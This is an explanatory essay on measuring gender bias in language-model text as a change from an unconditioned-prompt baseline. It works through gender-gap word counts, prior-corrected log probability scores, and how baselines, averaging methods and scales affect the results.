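# Measuring gender bias in language models as change from an unconditioned baseline

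## What does a gender bias score for generated text measure?

A gender bias score for generated text measures how far a language model's output leans toward men or toward women. A language model is a program that continues text. A user types an instruction, called the prompt, and the model produces a story, a letter or an answer. Researchers who study bias often ask for stories, because the prompt can leave the characters' gender unspecified and the model usually specifies it in the output.

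### One prompt, many texts

The same prompt gives different texts on different runs. A model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a weighted random draw then picks one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At zero, the draw should always pick the most likely token. Above zero, it sometimes picks less likely ones, and one different token early in a story, such as "she" instead of "he", can change everything after it.

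A single story about a male bear is therefore poor evidence of bias. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Should Be Generated?* that an invented character has no true demographic identity, so no single output is an error and only a collection of outputs can show bias. Researchers therefore run a prompt many times and average the results. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, opened 75 separate sessions for each of 106 occupations with each of ten models, so that no story could influence the next. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, gave six models the opening of a story about a talking animal and ran every combination of animal, setting and temperature 50 times. Varying the temperature barely changed the split between masculine and feminine animals.

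Such an average describes a model only on a particular task. Both studies tested OpenAI's GPT-4o. When Chen and colleagues asked for the opening of a story about someone in a given job, GPT-4o wrote mostly about women. When Finkley and colleagues had it finish the animal story, 40.2% of its animals were masculine and 2.8% feminine.

### Counting gendered words

*Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues, 2025) scores children's stories with a simple count called the gender gap. The count uses a lexicon, a fixed list of 14,255 gendered terms (7,307 male and 6,948 female) that includes first names such as Patrick, nouns such as "madame", and pronouns. The researchers built the lexicon from two published word lists, removing neutral words and adding missing ones such as "his" and "hers".

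The count finds every word in a story that is on the list. Dividing the male words and the female words by the total gives two shares, and the gap is the male share minus the female share:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{N_{\text{male}}}{N_{\text{male}}+N_{\text{female}}} - \frac{N_{\text{female}}}{N_{\text{male}}+N_{\text{female}}}$$

A story with 6 male and 2 female words has shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so its score, the male share minus the female share, is +0.5. A story with only male words scores +1, one with only female words −1, and one with equal numbers 0. A longer story with 60 male and 20 female words also scores +0.5, because the score depends only on the shares. But a story with a single gendered word can only score +1 or −1, which makes very short texts look extreme.

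The gap is averaged over stories, and pooling the words from all the stories can give a different result. Suppose a second story, whose only gendered word is "girl", is added to the story above. Its gap is −1, so the average of the two stories is −0.25, a lean toward women. Pooling their words gives 6 male and 3 female, a gap of +0.33, which is a lean toward men. An average of zero is also ambiguous, because every story may be balanced, or half may contain only boys and half only girls.

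A story with no gendered words has no gap, because the formula would divide by zero. Masoudian and colleagues left such stories out, but they had only 127, all from one small model, so the choice hardly matters there. It would matter a great deal for the 23,800 talking-animal stories that Finkley and colleagues collected. In 57.2% of these, the text either calls the animal "it" or repeats a noun such as "the pig". Another 9,673 stories have a masculine animal and 513 a feminine one. If masculine stories score +1 and feminine ones −1, the average is about +0.90 when the neutral stories are left out and about +0.38 when they count as zero. Both figures are correct, so anyone comparing scores from two studies needs to know which rule each one followed.

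### What the count leaves out

The gap measures how often gendered words occur, not who does what. Masoudian and colleagues print a sample story generated from a prompt that named the trait "gossiping". A girl whispers a secret to her brother, the two share it with their friends, and the brother declares that it was good gossip. A hand count gives 11 female words and 7 male ones, for a gap of −0.22. Part of that lean comes from the phrase "her brother", which refers to a boy but adds one word to each side each of the six times it occurs. Both children gossip, but the score would be identical if only the brother did and the gendered words stayed the same. Masoudian and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot identify which gender a story casts as, for instance, the aggressor.

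Texts with the same number of gendered words can also differ in how they portray people, which a word count cannot detect. For example, *Biased Tales* (2025) reports that attributes related to appearance rise by 55.26% in its stories when the prompt makes the protagonist a girl instead of a boy.

Finkley and colleagues addressed part of this problem with coreference resolution, software that works out which character each pronoun refers to, so that a "she" referring to a farmer is not counted for the bear. On 200 stories that they labelled by hand, the software reached an average accuracy score (F1) of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Matching pronouns to the right character still doesn't show what that character does.

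The measure leaves out non-binary characters because its lexicon has only male and female words, and a character whom the text calls "they" adds to neither count. How many characters it misses will depend on the task. In the stories about talking animals, Finkley and colleagues found only two that used "they" for a single animal.

Names that both sexes use can also distort the score. Another sample story concerns "a kind old man named Sam" who teaches children to draw and count. The name occurs seven times, and "man", "he", "him" and "his" once each. If the lexicon lists Sam as male, the gap is +1. If it lists Sam as female, the gap is −0.27, a lean toward women, although the only named character is a man. Such errors may partly cancel across thousands of stories, but they need not, since models tend to reuse the same few names. Chen and colleagues inferred gender from the main character's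 name alone. They used a classifier that estimates how strongly each name leans to one sex, and dropped names that it placed within a point of fifty-fifty. The classifier agreed with their own labels on 98.77% of 3,000 stories.

Other scores for generated text measure something else entirely:

- Sentiment: *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) rates texts from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive) and compares the ratings by gender, with 0.14 for female and 0.11 for male texts from GPT-4o mini.
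- Agentic language, meaning words to do with drive and achievement: Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, counted 34.88 such words per 1,000 tokens in bedtime stories for a son and 32.14 in stories for a daughter.
- Closeness to stereotyped words: Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, turn each sentence into a vector, subtract its similarity to female-stereotyped language from its similarity to male-stereotyped language, and keep the most lopsided sentence as the score of the whole text.

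A text can lean one way on one of these scores and the other way on the next, or not at all.

### Conditioned and unconditioned prompts

A researcher can calculate any gender bias score for two kinds of prompt. A conditioned prompt sets a task and asks for one or more attributes, which are traits or features such as "caring", "aggressive" or "bad ending". An unconditioned prompt sets the task without naming any attribute. Some studies call this a no-attribute or default prompt.

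Masoudian and colleagues used two prompts. The unconditioned prompt requests a story of one or two paragraphs in very simple words that a three-year-old would probably understand. The conditioned prompt adds one sentence: "The story should be about humans and follows this trait: Bad Ending." Neither prompt mentions men or women, so any lean toward one gender in the stories comes from the model. The unconditioned prompt still fixes the readership, length and vocabulary, so the average gap it yields is a default for toddlers' stories, which could differ from the same model's default for crime fiction.

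### What to compare a score with

If a model's stories average +0.3, whether that is a lot, or a fault, depends on what the score is compared with. Zheng and colleagues prompted each of six models 30 times to create a chief executive in the United States, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. Repeated prompting can show what the models produce, but not what they ought to produce. The researchers list several possible targets: 33.0%, the share of women among current US chief executives; 49.8%, their share of the resident population; 50%, for equal categories; or no target at all. A model at 77% is 44 percentage points above the share among current chief executives and 27 above an equal split.

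There are broadly four things to compare a score with: equality, real-world statistics, human answers to the same task, and the model's own default.

Equality needs no outside data. Masoudian and colleagues adopt it when they describe a gap of zero as ideal.

Comparing generated text with real-world statistics requires choosing a population, and Zheng and colleagues think this choice needs an argument. Workforce figures reflect the outcome of schooling, hiring, promotion and discrimination. Using them as the standard makes matching that outcome the goal, which suits a simulation of the labour market but is harder to defend when the prompt doesn't ask for a typical character. Zheng and colleagues prefer to use the residents of the country named in the prompt, though they grant that this too rests on a premise others may reject. For gender in the United States, this standard is nearly the same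 as equality. Across all the characteristics, roles and countries they tested, however, switching between the two standards while keeping the texts unchanged moved the measured distance by an average of 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Studies still commonly compare generated text with the workforce. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compares invented workers in 41 occupations with US labour statistics and finds women modestly overrepresented on average, with wide variation between jobs. Chen and colleagues found that all ten of their models wrote stories with fewer men than the labour statistics would imply, by 14 to 29 percentage points averaged over occupations. But when they ranked the jobs by their share of men in the stories, every model's ranking matched people's stereotypes about the jobs more closely than it matched the actual workforce.

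There are no population statistics on the gender of talking animals, but human answers can serve as a baseline. The Pudding (2025), a data-journalism outlet, had more than 1,300 people complete a story in which an animal says that it must go to the river, without telling them what the experiment was about. Finkley and colleagues gave language models the same task almost word for word, and added stories set around a farm, a kitchen and a store. In the human stories, 39.8% of the animals were masculine, 13.4% feminine and 46.7% neutral. The models' averages across all four settings were 40.6%, 2.2% and 57.2%, but only their river stories are directly comparable with the human ones. In those, 31.6% of the animals were masculine, 2.8% feminine and 65.6% neutral, so the models produced fewer animals of either gender than people did, and the shortfall was proportionally much larger for feminine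 animals. The respondents were readers of one website, not a cross-section of the public. They also imagined about three masculine animals for every feminine one, so a model that matched them exactly would still count as biased on a test that expects equal numbers.

Researchers can measure gender bias against the model's own default, without a census or survey. They run the unconditioned prompt many times, take the average score as the baseline, and subtract it from the score under a conditioned prompt. The difference is how far the model's output moved toward men or women when the prompt asked for a caring character, an aggressive one or a bad ending.

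## Why compare a model with its own default rather than with equality?

The score for a conditioned prompt combines the model's default lean on that task with the effect of the attribute, and comparing the score with equality doesn't separate them. Suppose two models both average a gender gap of +0.2 (60% male words and 40% female) when the prompt asks for a caring character. When the prompt names no attribute, the first averages +0.4 and the second averages 0. The models look identical when compared with equality, but the word "caring" moved the first model 0.2 toward women and the second 0.2 toward men. Only the first change fits the stereotype of caring as feminine.

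Masoudian and colleagues subtract the no-attribute average because they want to know how an attribute changes a bias the model already has. GPT-4o's average gap in their unconditioned stories was +0.432. Naming one stereotypically feminine attribute lowered it by 0.206 on average, a large drop but not enough to bring it to zero. Someone who looked only at the absolute score would see that the stories still favoured men and could easily conclude that the attribute had no effect.

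### The log probability bias score

The idea is older than chatbots. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, applied it to BERT, a Google model from 2018 that predicts missing words in a sentence. To find out whether BERT links programming with men, one could simply compare the probabilities of "he" and "she" in "[blank] is a programmer". The trouble is that BERT may prefer "he" in any sentence of that shape. Kurita and colleagues therefore corrected each probability for how likely the word was before the job came into it:

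1. Write a template sentence with a target word ("he") and an attribute ("programmer").
2. Hide the target and record the probability of "he" in "[blank] is a programmer".
3. Hide the attribute as well and record the probability of "he" in the first gap of "[blank] is a [blank]". This is the prior.
4. Divide the first probability by the prior and take the logarithm.

The same steps for "she" give a second number, and the difference between the two is the log probability bias score:

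$$\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{he}\mid\text{programmer})}{P_{\text{prior}}(\text{he})} - \log\frac{P(\text{she}\mid\text{programmer})}{P_{\text{prior}}(\text{she})}$$

In an invented example, "he" has a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.2 in the programmer sentence, and other words share the rest. In the sentence with two gaps, "he" has 0.5 and "she" 0.25. The word "programmer" therefore multiplies the probability of "he" by 1.2 and that of "she" by 0.8. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.182 and −0.223, so the score is 0.405. Without the correction, the score would be the log of 0.6 divided by 0.2, which is 1.099. The difference of 0.693 is the log of 0.5 divided by 0.25, the model's preference for "he" before the job is named. Naming the job raises "he" from twice as likely as "she" to three times as likely.

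The correction can also reverse the sign. If the model gave "he" a probability of 0.4 and "she" 0.3 in "[blank] is a nurse", the raw log ratio would be +0.288, suggesting that the model associates nursing with men. Relative to the same prior, the score would be −0.405, because the odds of "he" over "she" would have fallen from 2 to 1.33.

Kurita and colleagues compared their score with the established method at the time, the Word Embedding Association Test. That test uses embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words, to check, for example, whether male words are closer to career words than to family words. On BERT, it found no significant association (at the 1% level) in any of five categories, which ranged from career and family to flowers and insects. The new score found a significant association in all five. The comparison was not exact, because Kurita and colleagues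 replaced many of the test's original words with common ones such as "he" and "she" to keep their sentences grammatical.

They also scored lists of real words. Of the job titles held by the 1,000 best-paid employees in a dataset from Montgomery County, Maryland, 88.5% were more strongly associated with "he" than with "she". The same was true of 80.0% of a list of positive character traits and 78.9% of a list of negative ones. These figures already allow for BERT's prior, so subtracting a default does not by itself centre the results on zero. Since most words shifted towards "he" whether they were positive or negative, part of the cause may be the bare sentence used as the baseline.

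A later study, *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (Bartl, Nissim and Gatt, 2020), compared such scores with the gender makeup of 60 professions. It put each profession into five templates with words such as "my mother" and "my son". A positive score means that naming the profession made the person word more likely than its prior (BERT's default), and a negative score means less likely. Professions with mostly male workers scored −0.83 for female words and +0.16 for male ones, while those with mostly female workers scored +0.50 and −0.68. Both results match the labour market. But 20 professions that employ about as many women as men scored −0.35 for female words and +0.05 for male ones, so naming an evenly split job still made female words less likely than BERT's default.

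The method failed in German because the noun for a profession usually reveals the worker's sex (a female firefighter is a *Feuerwehrfrau*), so restoring the noun revealed the answer. Female words scored about 2.1 and male words about 1.4 in all three groups of professions, regardless of who actually does the job. A comparison with the default works only if the attribute does not itself indicate a gender.

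### Rare words and unstable priors

Dividing by the prior is unreliable when the prior is tiny. In *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages*, BehnamGhader and Milios (2022) tried the correction on English, Greek and Persian models, using names of nationalities instead of pronouns, and reported that it "performed extremely poorly". BERT-type models do not estimate very low probabilities accurately, and a small error in the denominator becomes a large error in the ratio. Suppose the probability of a common nationality rises from 0.01 to 0.02 when the sentence ends in "are rude", a ratio of 2. The probability of a rare one rises from 0.000001 to 0.00005, a ratio of 50, although the model would almost never produce it in either sentence. BehnamGhader and Milios switched to scoring whole sentences because rare words dominated the results.

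"He" and "she" are common words, so their priors are seldom that small, but they can still be unreliable. Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, examined five training runs of BERT that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts the process. They scored 923 professions at many points late in training, when the scores ought to have settled. The size of the fluctuations seemed to depend heavily on the seed when they applied the correction, but the runs looked much more alike without it. The difference came from the prior, which Tang and Jiang had estimated from a single template, as earlier studies did. An error in the prior multiplies the ratio for every profession by the same factor, so the order of the professions stays the same, but all of them can appear to lean further toward men, or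 toward women, than they do.

This problem is less severe in studies of generated stories because they subtract an average gap instead of dividing by a probability, so no denominator can approach zero. Masoudian and colleagues also averaged over thousands of unconditioned stories per model, while Tang and Jiang used one sentence.

### When a departure from the default reflects real frequencies

A model's movement away from its default may reflect a real difference between men and women. Some diseases are more common in men, so a model trained on medical records should raise the probability of a male patient when a note mentions one of them. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) trained a BERT model further on notes from a hospital's intensive care unit and computed prior-corrected scores for male and female words in sentences about eight medical topics. The male and female scores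 differed significantly for two topics before this training and for seven after it. Zhang and colleagues warn that a significant difference need not mean unintended bias, because many conditions are not equally common in men and women, and they report the share of men among the patients with each condition.

Men were about 56% of the patients in the study's main cohort and 64.6% of those with HIV, so as a rough estimate, mentioning HIV should multiply the odds that a patient is male by about 1.4. The model's scores were 0.616 for male words and −1.247 for female ones, a difference of 1.86, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by more than six. The real frequencies therefore explain the direction of the shift but only a small part of its size.

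The proportions of men and women among the patients explain even less for high blood pressure. Men were 55.8% of the patients with that diagnosis, almost exactly their share of the cohort, so mentioning the diagnosis should have changed little. The scores still differed by 0.84 in favour of men. Zhang and colleagues single out this condition because it is about equally common in both sexes in the general population. For mental illness, the shift went in the opposite direction from the patient data. Women were 51.6% of the patients, but the model's scores favoured men by 0.35.

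Comparing a model with its own default can detect a shift, but judging whether that shift is justified requires figures from outside the model. Such figures exist for diseases and jobs. It is hard to say what they would be for a trait like "gossiping" in a story about invented children.

### The same comparison in newer models

In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) use a modern version of the score. They take the log odds of a female word over a male one after a sentence such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store", then subtract the same value for a control sentence in which someone walks down the street. They add a tiny constant to every probability to avoid division by zero. Across four models, the score moved toward the stereotyped gender by an average of 0.66, even though the person had nothing to do with the stereotyped thing. When the person did engage with it,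 for example by shopping at the store, the score moved by 0.81.

This works only for base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Chat models give "he" and "she" negligible probability there, so researchers have to generate answers and count them. Chen, West and Gonen also did this, asking nine models for the person's likely gender. When the person passed something stereotypically feminine, such as a cosmetics store, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% in the control to 34.8%. Women are still underrepresented relative to a 50% standard, even though their share is more than double that in the control.

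### Ten models that wrote mostly about women

So far the default has mostly leaned toward men, but the clearest case for looking past a model's overall lean comes from ten models that lean toward women. Chen and colleagues tested them for *More Women, Same Stereotypes*. They had Llama 3.2, three sizes of Gemma 2, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and four versions of Gemini each write 7,950 story openings about characters in 106 occupations.

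Across the ten models, 35 occupations had female characters in at least 80% of stories, while only 5 had male characters that often. In the median occupation, every model made fewer than 20% of the characters men, compared with 47.3% in US labour statistics. From these counts alone, the models would seem to have abandoned the old stereotypes or even reversed them.

However, every model's ranking of the jobs by their share of men follows stereotypes more closely than the workforce. The stereotypes come from a 2003 study in which people rated how masculine or feminine each job seemed. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of jobs two rankings put in the same order. It is 1 if they agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. A tau of 0.74 means that, leaving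 ties aside, about 87% of pairs are in the same order.

| Model | Tau with stereotype ratings | Tau with workforce | Average male share minus workforce share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 | 0.66 | −14.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.62 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.70 | 0.64 | −20.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.61 | −28.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.67 | 0.59 | −21.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.64 | 0.56 | −29.2 |
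| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.64 | 0.55 | −22.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.64 | 0.54 | −19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.54 | −19.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 0.34 | −17.5 |

For GPT-4o the two taus differ only slightly. Chen and colleagues report significance tests for each tau separately, so the tests do not show that any single model's difference is more than chance. The last column varies independently of the others, so a model's overall lean is a poor predictor of how it sorts the jobs. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B had the strongest lean toward women and Gemini 1.5 Pro one of the weaker ones, yet Flash-8B kept closer to the stereotyped order.

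Counting how many jobs fall above or below 50% men can hide a stereotype. Suppose a model makes 40% of its engineers, 15% of its lawyers and 5% of its nurses men. Compared with 50%, all three jobs lean toward women. Compared with the model's average of 20% across the three jobs, engineers are 20 points more male, lawyers 5 points less and nurses 15 points less, which is the familiar stereotype. Chen and colleagues ranked the jobs rather than subtracting an average. This has a similar effect, because subtracting the same number from every job leaves their order unchanged, but a ranking doesn't show how far apart the jobs are.

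Unlike the default that Kurita and colleagues used, the average in this example is calculated from the jobs themselves. Some jobs must therefore fall above it and some below, and adding ten more masculine jobs to the list would move it. A baseline from an unconditioned prompt does not depend on the list, so all the jobs can fall on one side of it, as most of the Maryland job titles did. Neither kind of default applies to another task, since GPT-4o leans toward women in these occupation stories and toward men in the unconditioned children's stories of Masoudian and colleagues.

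### Why the lean and the pattern can come apart

Chen and colleagues suspect the lean toward women comes from the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. As evidence, they cite GPT-2 XL, which was built before such training was common and gave 82.0% of its stories a male protagonist. But GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in almost every other way.

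In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied one model, OLMo 3, whose developer publishes a copy from each stage of training. They had each copy write about workers in 15 occupations from prompts that didn't state the workers' gender. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after the first stage of later training, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. The base model's occupational stereotypes largely remained. A single absolute score would have combined the overall shift toward female characters with the stereotypes that were already there.

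The base model cannot follow instructions, so it needed a differently worded prompt, and some of the first jump may come from that wording. But the odds also rose across the three later copies, which shared a prompt. Later training is still not the whole explanation, because Gadhia and colleagues found in a wider check of 84 occupations that the base model already overrepresented women relative to labour statistics in nearly all of them.

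One can also separate lean from pattern without using the model's default. *Generating the Modal Worker* fits a curve for each model, relating the model's share of women in 41 occupations to the real share. The curve's height at the median occupation gives the general lean, and its steepness shows whether the model exaggerates the divisions between jobs. GPT-4, Mistral-medium and DeepSeek V3.1 overrepresented women by 7 to 11 percentage points at the median occupation, and Gemini 2.5 underrepresented them by 8 points. The curves hardly differed in steepness, with three models exaggerating the real divisions a little and Gemini barely at all.

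Comparing a model with real-world statistics requires a figure for every attribute. Statistics offices publish the share of women among electricians, but nobody publishes the true share among assertive characters or characters in stories with a bad ending. Generating a few hundred more stories from an unconditioned prompt provides a baseline for these attributes too, which is probably the strongest practical reason to use one.

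### Readers see the output

The obvious objection to measuring change from a baseline is that readers see only the absolute output. If eighteen of the twenty stories a child hears from a model are about boys, it makes no difference to the child that the unconditioned prompt would have given nineteen. *Generating the Modal Worker* reports that for DeepSeek and Mistral, every profile generated for a typical occupation had the same gender. The study also cites research in which people who did not see themselves in a profession were less likely to think of it as a career open to them, an effect that depends on the absolute output.

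This objection limits the uses of the change from baseline. A publisher deciding whether to use a model for children's books needs the absolute score, as well as much information that word counts don't capture. The change is useful to someone who wants to know how the word "caring" affected the score. Masoudian and colleagues report both figures for each model.

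## How is the change from baseline calculated and read?

Masoudian and colleagues calculate a change for every conditioned story. They take the story's gender gap and subtract the average gap of the stories that the same model wrote from the unconditioned prompt:

$$\Delta_i = \text{gap}_i - \mu_m$$

Here $i$ is the story, $m$ is the model and $\mu_m$ is the model's baseline. The change for an attribute or group of attributes is the average of these values. Because the same baseline is subtracted from every story's gap, this average equals the average conditioned gap minus the baseline.

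In this invented sample, a model writes three stories from each prompt:

| Prompt | Male words | Female words | Gap | Gap minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attribute | 8 | 2 | +0.6 | |
| No attribute | 3 | 1 | +0.5 | |
| No attribute | 4 | 6 | −0.2 | |
| "Caring" | 3 | 7 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| "Caring" | 5 | 5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| "Caring" | 11 | 9 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

The unconditioned stories average +0.3, which is the baseline. The "caring" stories average −0.1, so their change is −0.4. One "caring" story has five words of each gender and scores 0, but its change is −0.3 because a balanced story differs from what this model usually writes. A single story's change means little because the unconditioned stories themselves range from 0.5 below the baseline to 0.3 above it. A real study needs many more stories and a standard error.

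The gap is twice the male share, minus one, so a change in the gap is double the change in the male share. In the sample, the average male share falls from 65% to 45%, a drop of 20 percentage points, while the gap falls by 0.4. GPT-4o's reported change of −0.206 for feminine attributes is a drop of 10.3 percentage points in the male share, not 20.6.

### Averaging stories or pooling words

The formula gives every story equal weight, while pooling gives every gendered word equal weight, so the two results can have opposite signs. Suppose one story has 9 male words and 1 female word, and another has no male words and 2 female words. Their gaps of +0.8 and −1 average −0.1, but the pooled gap is +0.5 because the first story has five times as many gendered words.

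This can create or hide a change from baseline. Suppose those two stories are the unconditioned ones, and the conditioned prompt yields one story with 9 male words and 1 female word and another with no male words and 10 female ones. The gaps are again +0.8 and −1, so the per-story average stays at −0.1. But the pooled gap falls from +0.5 to −0.1, a change of −0.6. The attribute made the story about girls longer, or at least gave it more gendered words, and this affects only the pooled gap.

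*When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) traces Simpson's paradox to the same cause. In that paradox, one group has worse rates than another in every subgroup but a better rate overall, because the subgroups differ in size. Both ways of averaging are valid. The per-story average describes the typical story, while the pooled gap describes all the gendered words a child hears over a month of bedtime stories. A researcher has to use the same method for the baseline and the conditioned stories, or the measured change will partly reflect the switch in method.

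Statisticians who analyse online experiments face the same choice when they measure a ratio for each user. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) avoids averaging per-user ratios because some denominators may be zero. Similarly, the gap is undefined for a story with no gendered words. The paper also recommends analysing the numerator and denominator separately when the treatment can change both. For stories, this would mean reporting how many male and how many female words an attribute adds or removes, alongside the gap.

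The separate counts matter because a gap can narrow in different ways. If a story has 6 male and 4 female words, the gap closes if it gains two female words or loses two male ones. Muthukumarana and colleagues found that the ratio of agentic to communal words (words about warmth and relationships) was 16.3% higher in bedtime stories for sons than in those for daughters, but models differed in which count changed. GPT-4.1 used fewer communal words for sons than for daughters and about as many agentic ones, while Gemma 3 12B used more agentic words for sons and about as many communal ones.

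### Comparing two attributes

When a researcher compares two attributes within one model, the baseline drops out. Write $\bar{g}_a$ and $\bar{g}_b$ for the average gaps under attributes $a$ and $b$:

$$\Delta_a - \Delta_b = (\bar{g}_a - \mu_m) - (\bar{g}_b - \mu_m) = \bar{g}_a - \bar{g}_b$$

For GPT-4o, Masoudian and colleagues report an average change of +0.097 when the prompt names one stereotypically masculine attribute and −0.206 when it names a feminine one, a difference of 0.303. If the true baseline were 0.1 higher than the measured one, the changes would be −0.003 and −0.306, but the difference would still be 0.303.

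The claim that GPT-4o writes more male-leaning stories for masculine attributes than for feminine ones does not depend on a baseline, but the claim that masculine attributes make its stories more male-leaning than the default does. This second claim would be false if the baseline were 0.1 higher. It also has weaker statistical support, because the study's test did not distinguish the change of +0.097 from zero (p = 0.217).

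Subtracting one change from another also removes the effect of some faults in the prompts. In this study, the sentence that names the attribute also says that the story should be about humans. If those words alone shifted every story's gap by the same amount, the shift would cancel in the subtraction, but it would remain in each change taken separately.

Comparing one attribute across two models involves two baselines, and an error in either one affects the comparison. The difference between two attributes within each model, such as GPT-4o's 0.303, can safely be compared across models because the baseline cancels out in the subtraction.

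### What the sign means

A positive change means that the stories moved toward men, and a negative change means that they moved toward women. Neither says whether the stories became more or less equal, which also depends on where the model started:

| Baseline | Change | Conditioned gap | Change in the size of the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.43 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.20 | Closer to equality |
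| −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.13 | +0.07 | Further from equality |
| +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.30 | +0.20 | Past equality and further from it |

All three changes are negative, but only the one from +0.43 brings the stories closer to equality. To find out whether an attribute made the average more or less unequal, one has to drop the signs before subtracting:

$$\text{change in size} = |\bar{g}_a| - |\mu_m|$$

A positive result means a larger lean in either direction. A change reduces the lean only if it has the opposite sign from the baseline and is less than twice the baseline's size. For example, from a baseline of +0.10, any change between 0 and −0.20 brings the average closer to zero. At exactly −0.20, the model leans toward women as much as it used to lean toward men, and a larger negative change makes the lean greater than it was at baseline.

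Masoudian and colleagues describe positive changes as amplifying bias toward men and negative ones as mitigating it. This wording fits four of their five models, whose baselines lie between +0.386 and +0.468 and whose average changes are too small to bring them below zero. It doesn't fit the fifth, R1-7B, which is a compact version of DeepSeek's R1 and the smallest model they tested. Its baseline was −0.057, and naming two feminine attributes changed the gap by −0.068, much like the middle row of the table. That change counts as mitigation under the study's wording, but it more than doubled the model's lean toward women.

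Scores also cross zero in practice. Kumar and colleagues, whose score is positive for male-stereotyped language and negative for female-stereotyped language, compared texts written with and without a personality in the prompt. Adding a personality moved the median score from −0.032 to +0.022 for Gemma in English, and from −0.015 to +0.024 for Falcon in Hindi. Gemma's median changed more (by 0.054, against 0.039 for Falcon) but ended slightly closer to zero than it began, while Falcon's ended slightly further away. These differences in distance from zero are small compared with the standard deviation of individual texts' scores, which is about 0.04.

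Some measures take the absolute value of the gap between groups before subtracting the baseline. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (Feng, Fang and Evans, 2026) uses one called the Amplification Gap, which subtracts a model's default from the absolute difference between groups, so a positive value means more inequality.

The result also depends on whether one averages the gaps before or after dropping their signs. For example, ten unconditioned stories might each have a gap of +0.2, while five of the ten conditioned stories have only male words and the other five have only female words. The size of the average gap then falls from 0.2 to 0, but the average size of the gaps rises from 0.2 to 1. A parent who reads one story a night may care about both, since the first measures balance across all the stories and the second measures imbalance within each one.

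### Percentage points, log odds and ratios

The scale can decide which of two changes is larger. Suppose an attribute raises the male share from 50% to 60% in one model and from 90% to 95% in another:

| Male share | Change in percentage points | Change in gap | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 | +0.2 | +0.405 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | +0.1 | +0.747 |

The odds are the male share divided by the female share, and the log odds are their natural logarithm. Raising the male share from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1 to 1.5. Raising it from 90% to 95% raises the odds from 9 to 19, because the female share has halved. The model that started at 50% therefore reacted more strongly by the number of words changed, but less strongly by the proportion of female words lost.

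The gap can only range from −1 to +1, so GPT-4o's baseline of +0.432 can rise by at most 0.568 but fall by up to 1.432. This limit explains only a little of why masculine attributes had a smaller effect than feminine ones. Log odds have no upper or lower limit, so converting the figures to log odds provides a rough check. The baseline corresponds to a male share of 71.6%, which rises to about 76.5% with masculine attributes and falls to about 61.3% with feminine ones. In log odds, these changes are about +0.25 and −0.46. The fall is 2.1 times as large as the rise on the gap scale and 1.8 times as large in log odds.

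Log odds are hard to average across short stories. If every gendered word in a story is female, the odds are zero and the logarithm is minus infinity, so one such story makes the average useless. Researchers can instead take log odds of a pooled count or an average share, as in the check above. For stories, the difference in gaps is easier to use and explain, but log odds are worth adding when the models' defaults are far apart. In the children's story study, the four models that lean toward men by default have average male shares of 69% to 73%, close enough that the two scales should rank their changes in much the same order.

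A large percentage change can be a small absolute change when the words being counted are rare. In the bedtime stories studied by Muthukumarana and colleagues, career words were 112% more frequent for sons than for daughters after adjusting for differences between prompts, and words for high assertiveness were 19% more frequent. But career words appeared 0.017 times per 1,000 tokens for daughters and 0.037 times for sons, a difference of about one word in 50,000 tokens. Assertive words appeared 16.45 times per 1,000 tokens for daughters and 19.56 times for sons.

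Dividing a change in the gap by the baseline is riskier still, because a baseline can be close to zero. GPT-4o's change of −0.206 is a 48% reduction of its default lean, while R1-7B's change of −0.068, only a third as large, is a 119% increase of its own. *InterBias-SV* (2026), a study of speaker verification (software that checks people's identity by their voice), gives an extreme case. One model had a gender gap in its error rate of just −0.0022 on clean recordings. Dividing the gaps under various kinds of noise by that number gave ratios from −37.7 to +8.2, which the study reports to demonstrate instability, not to estimate bias.

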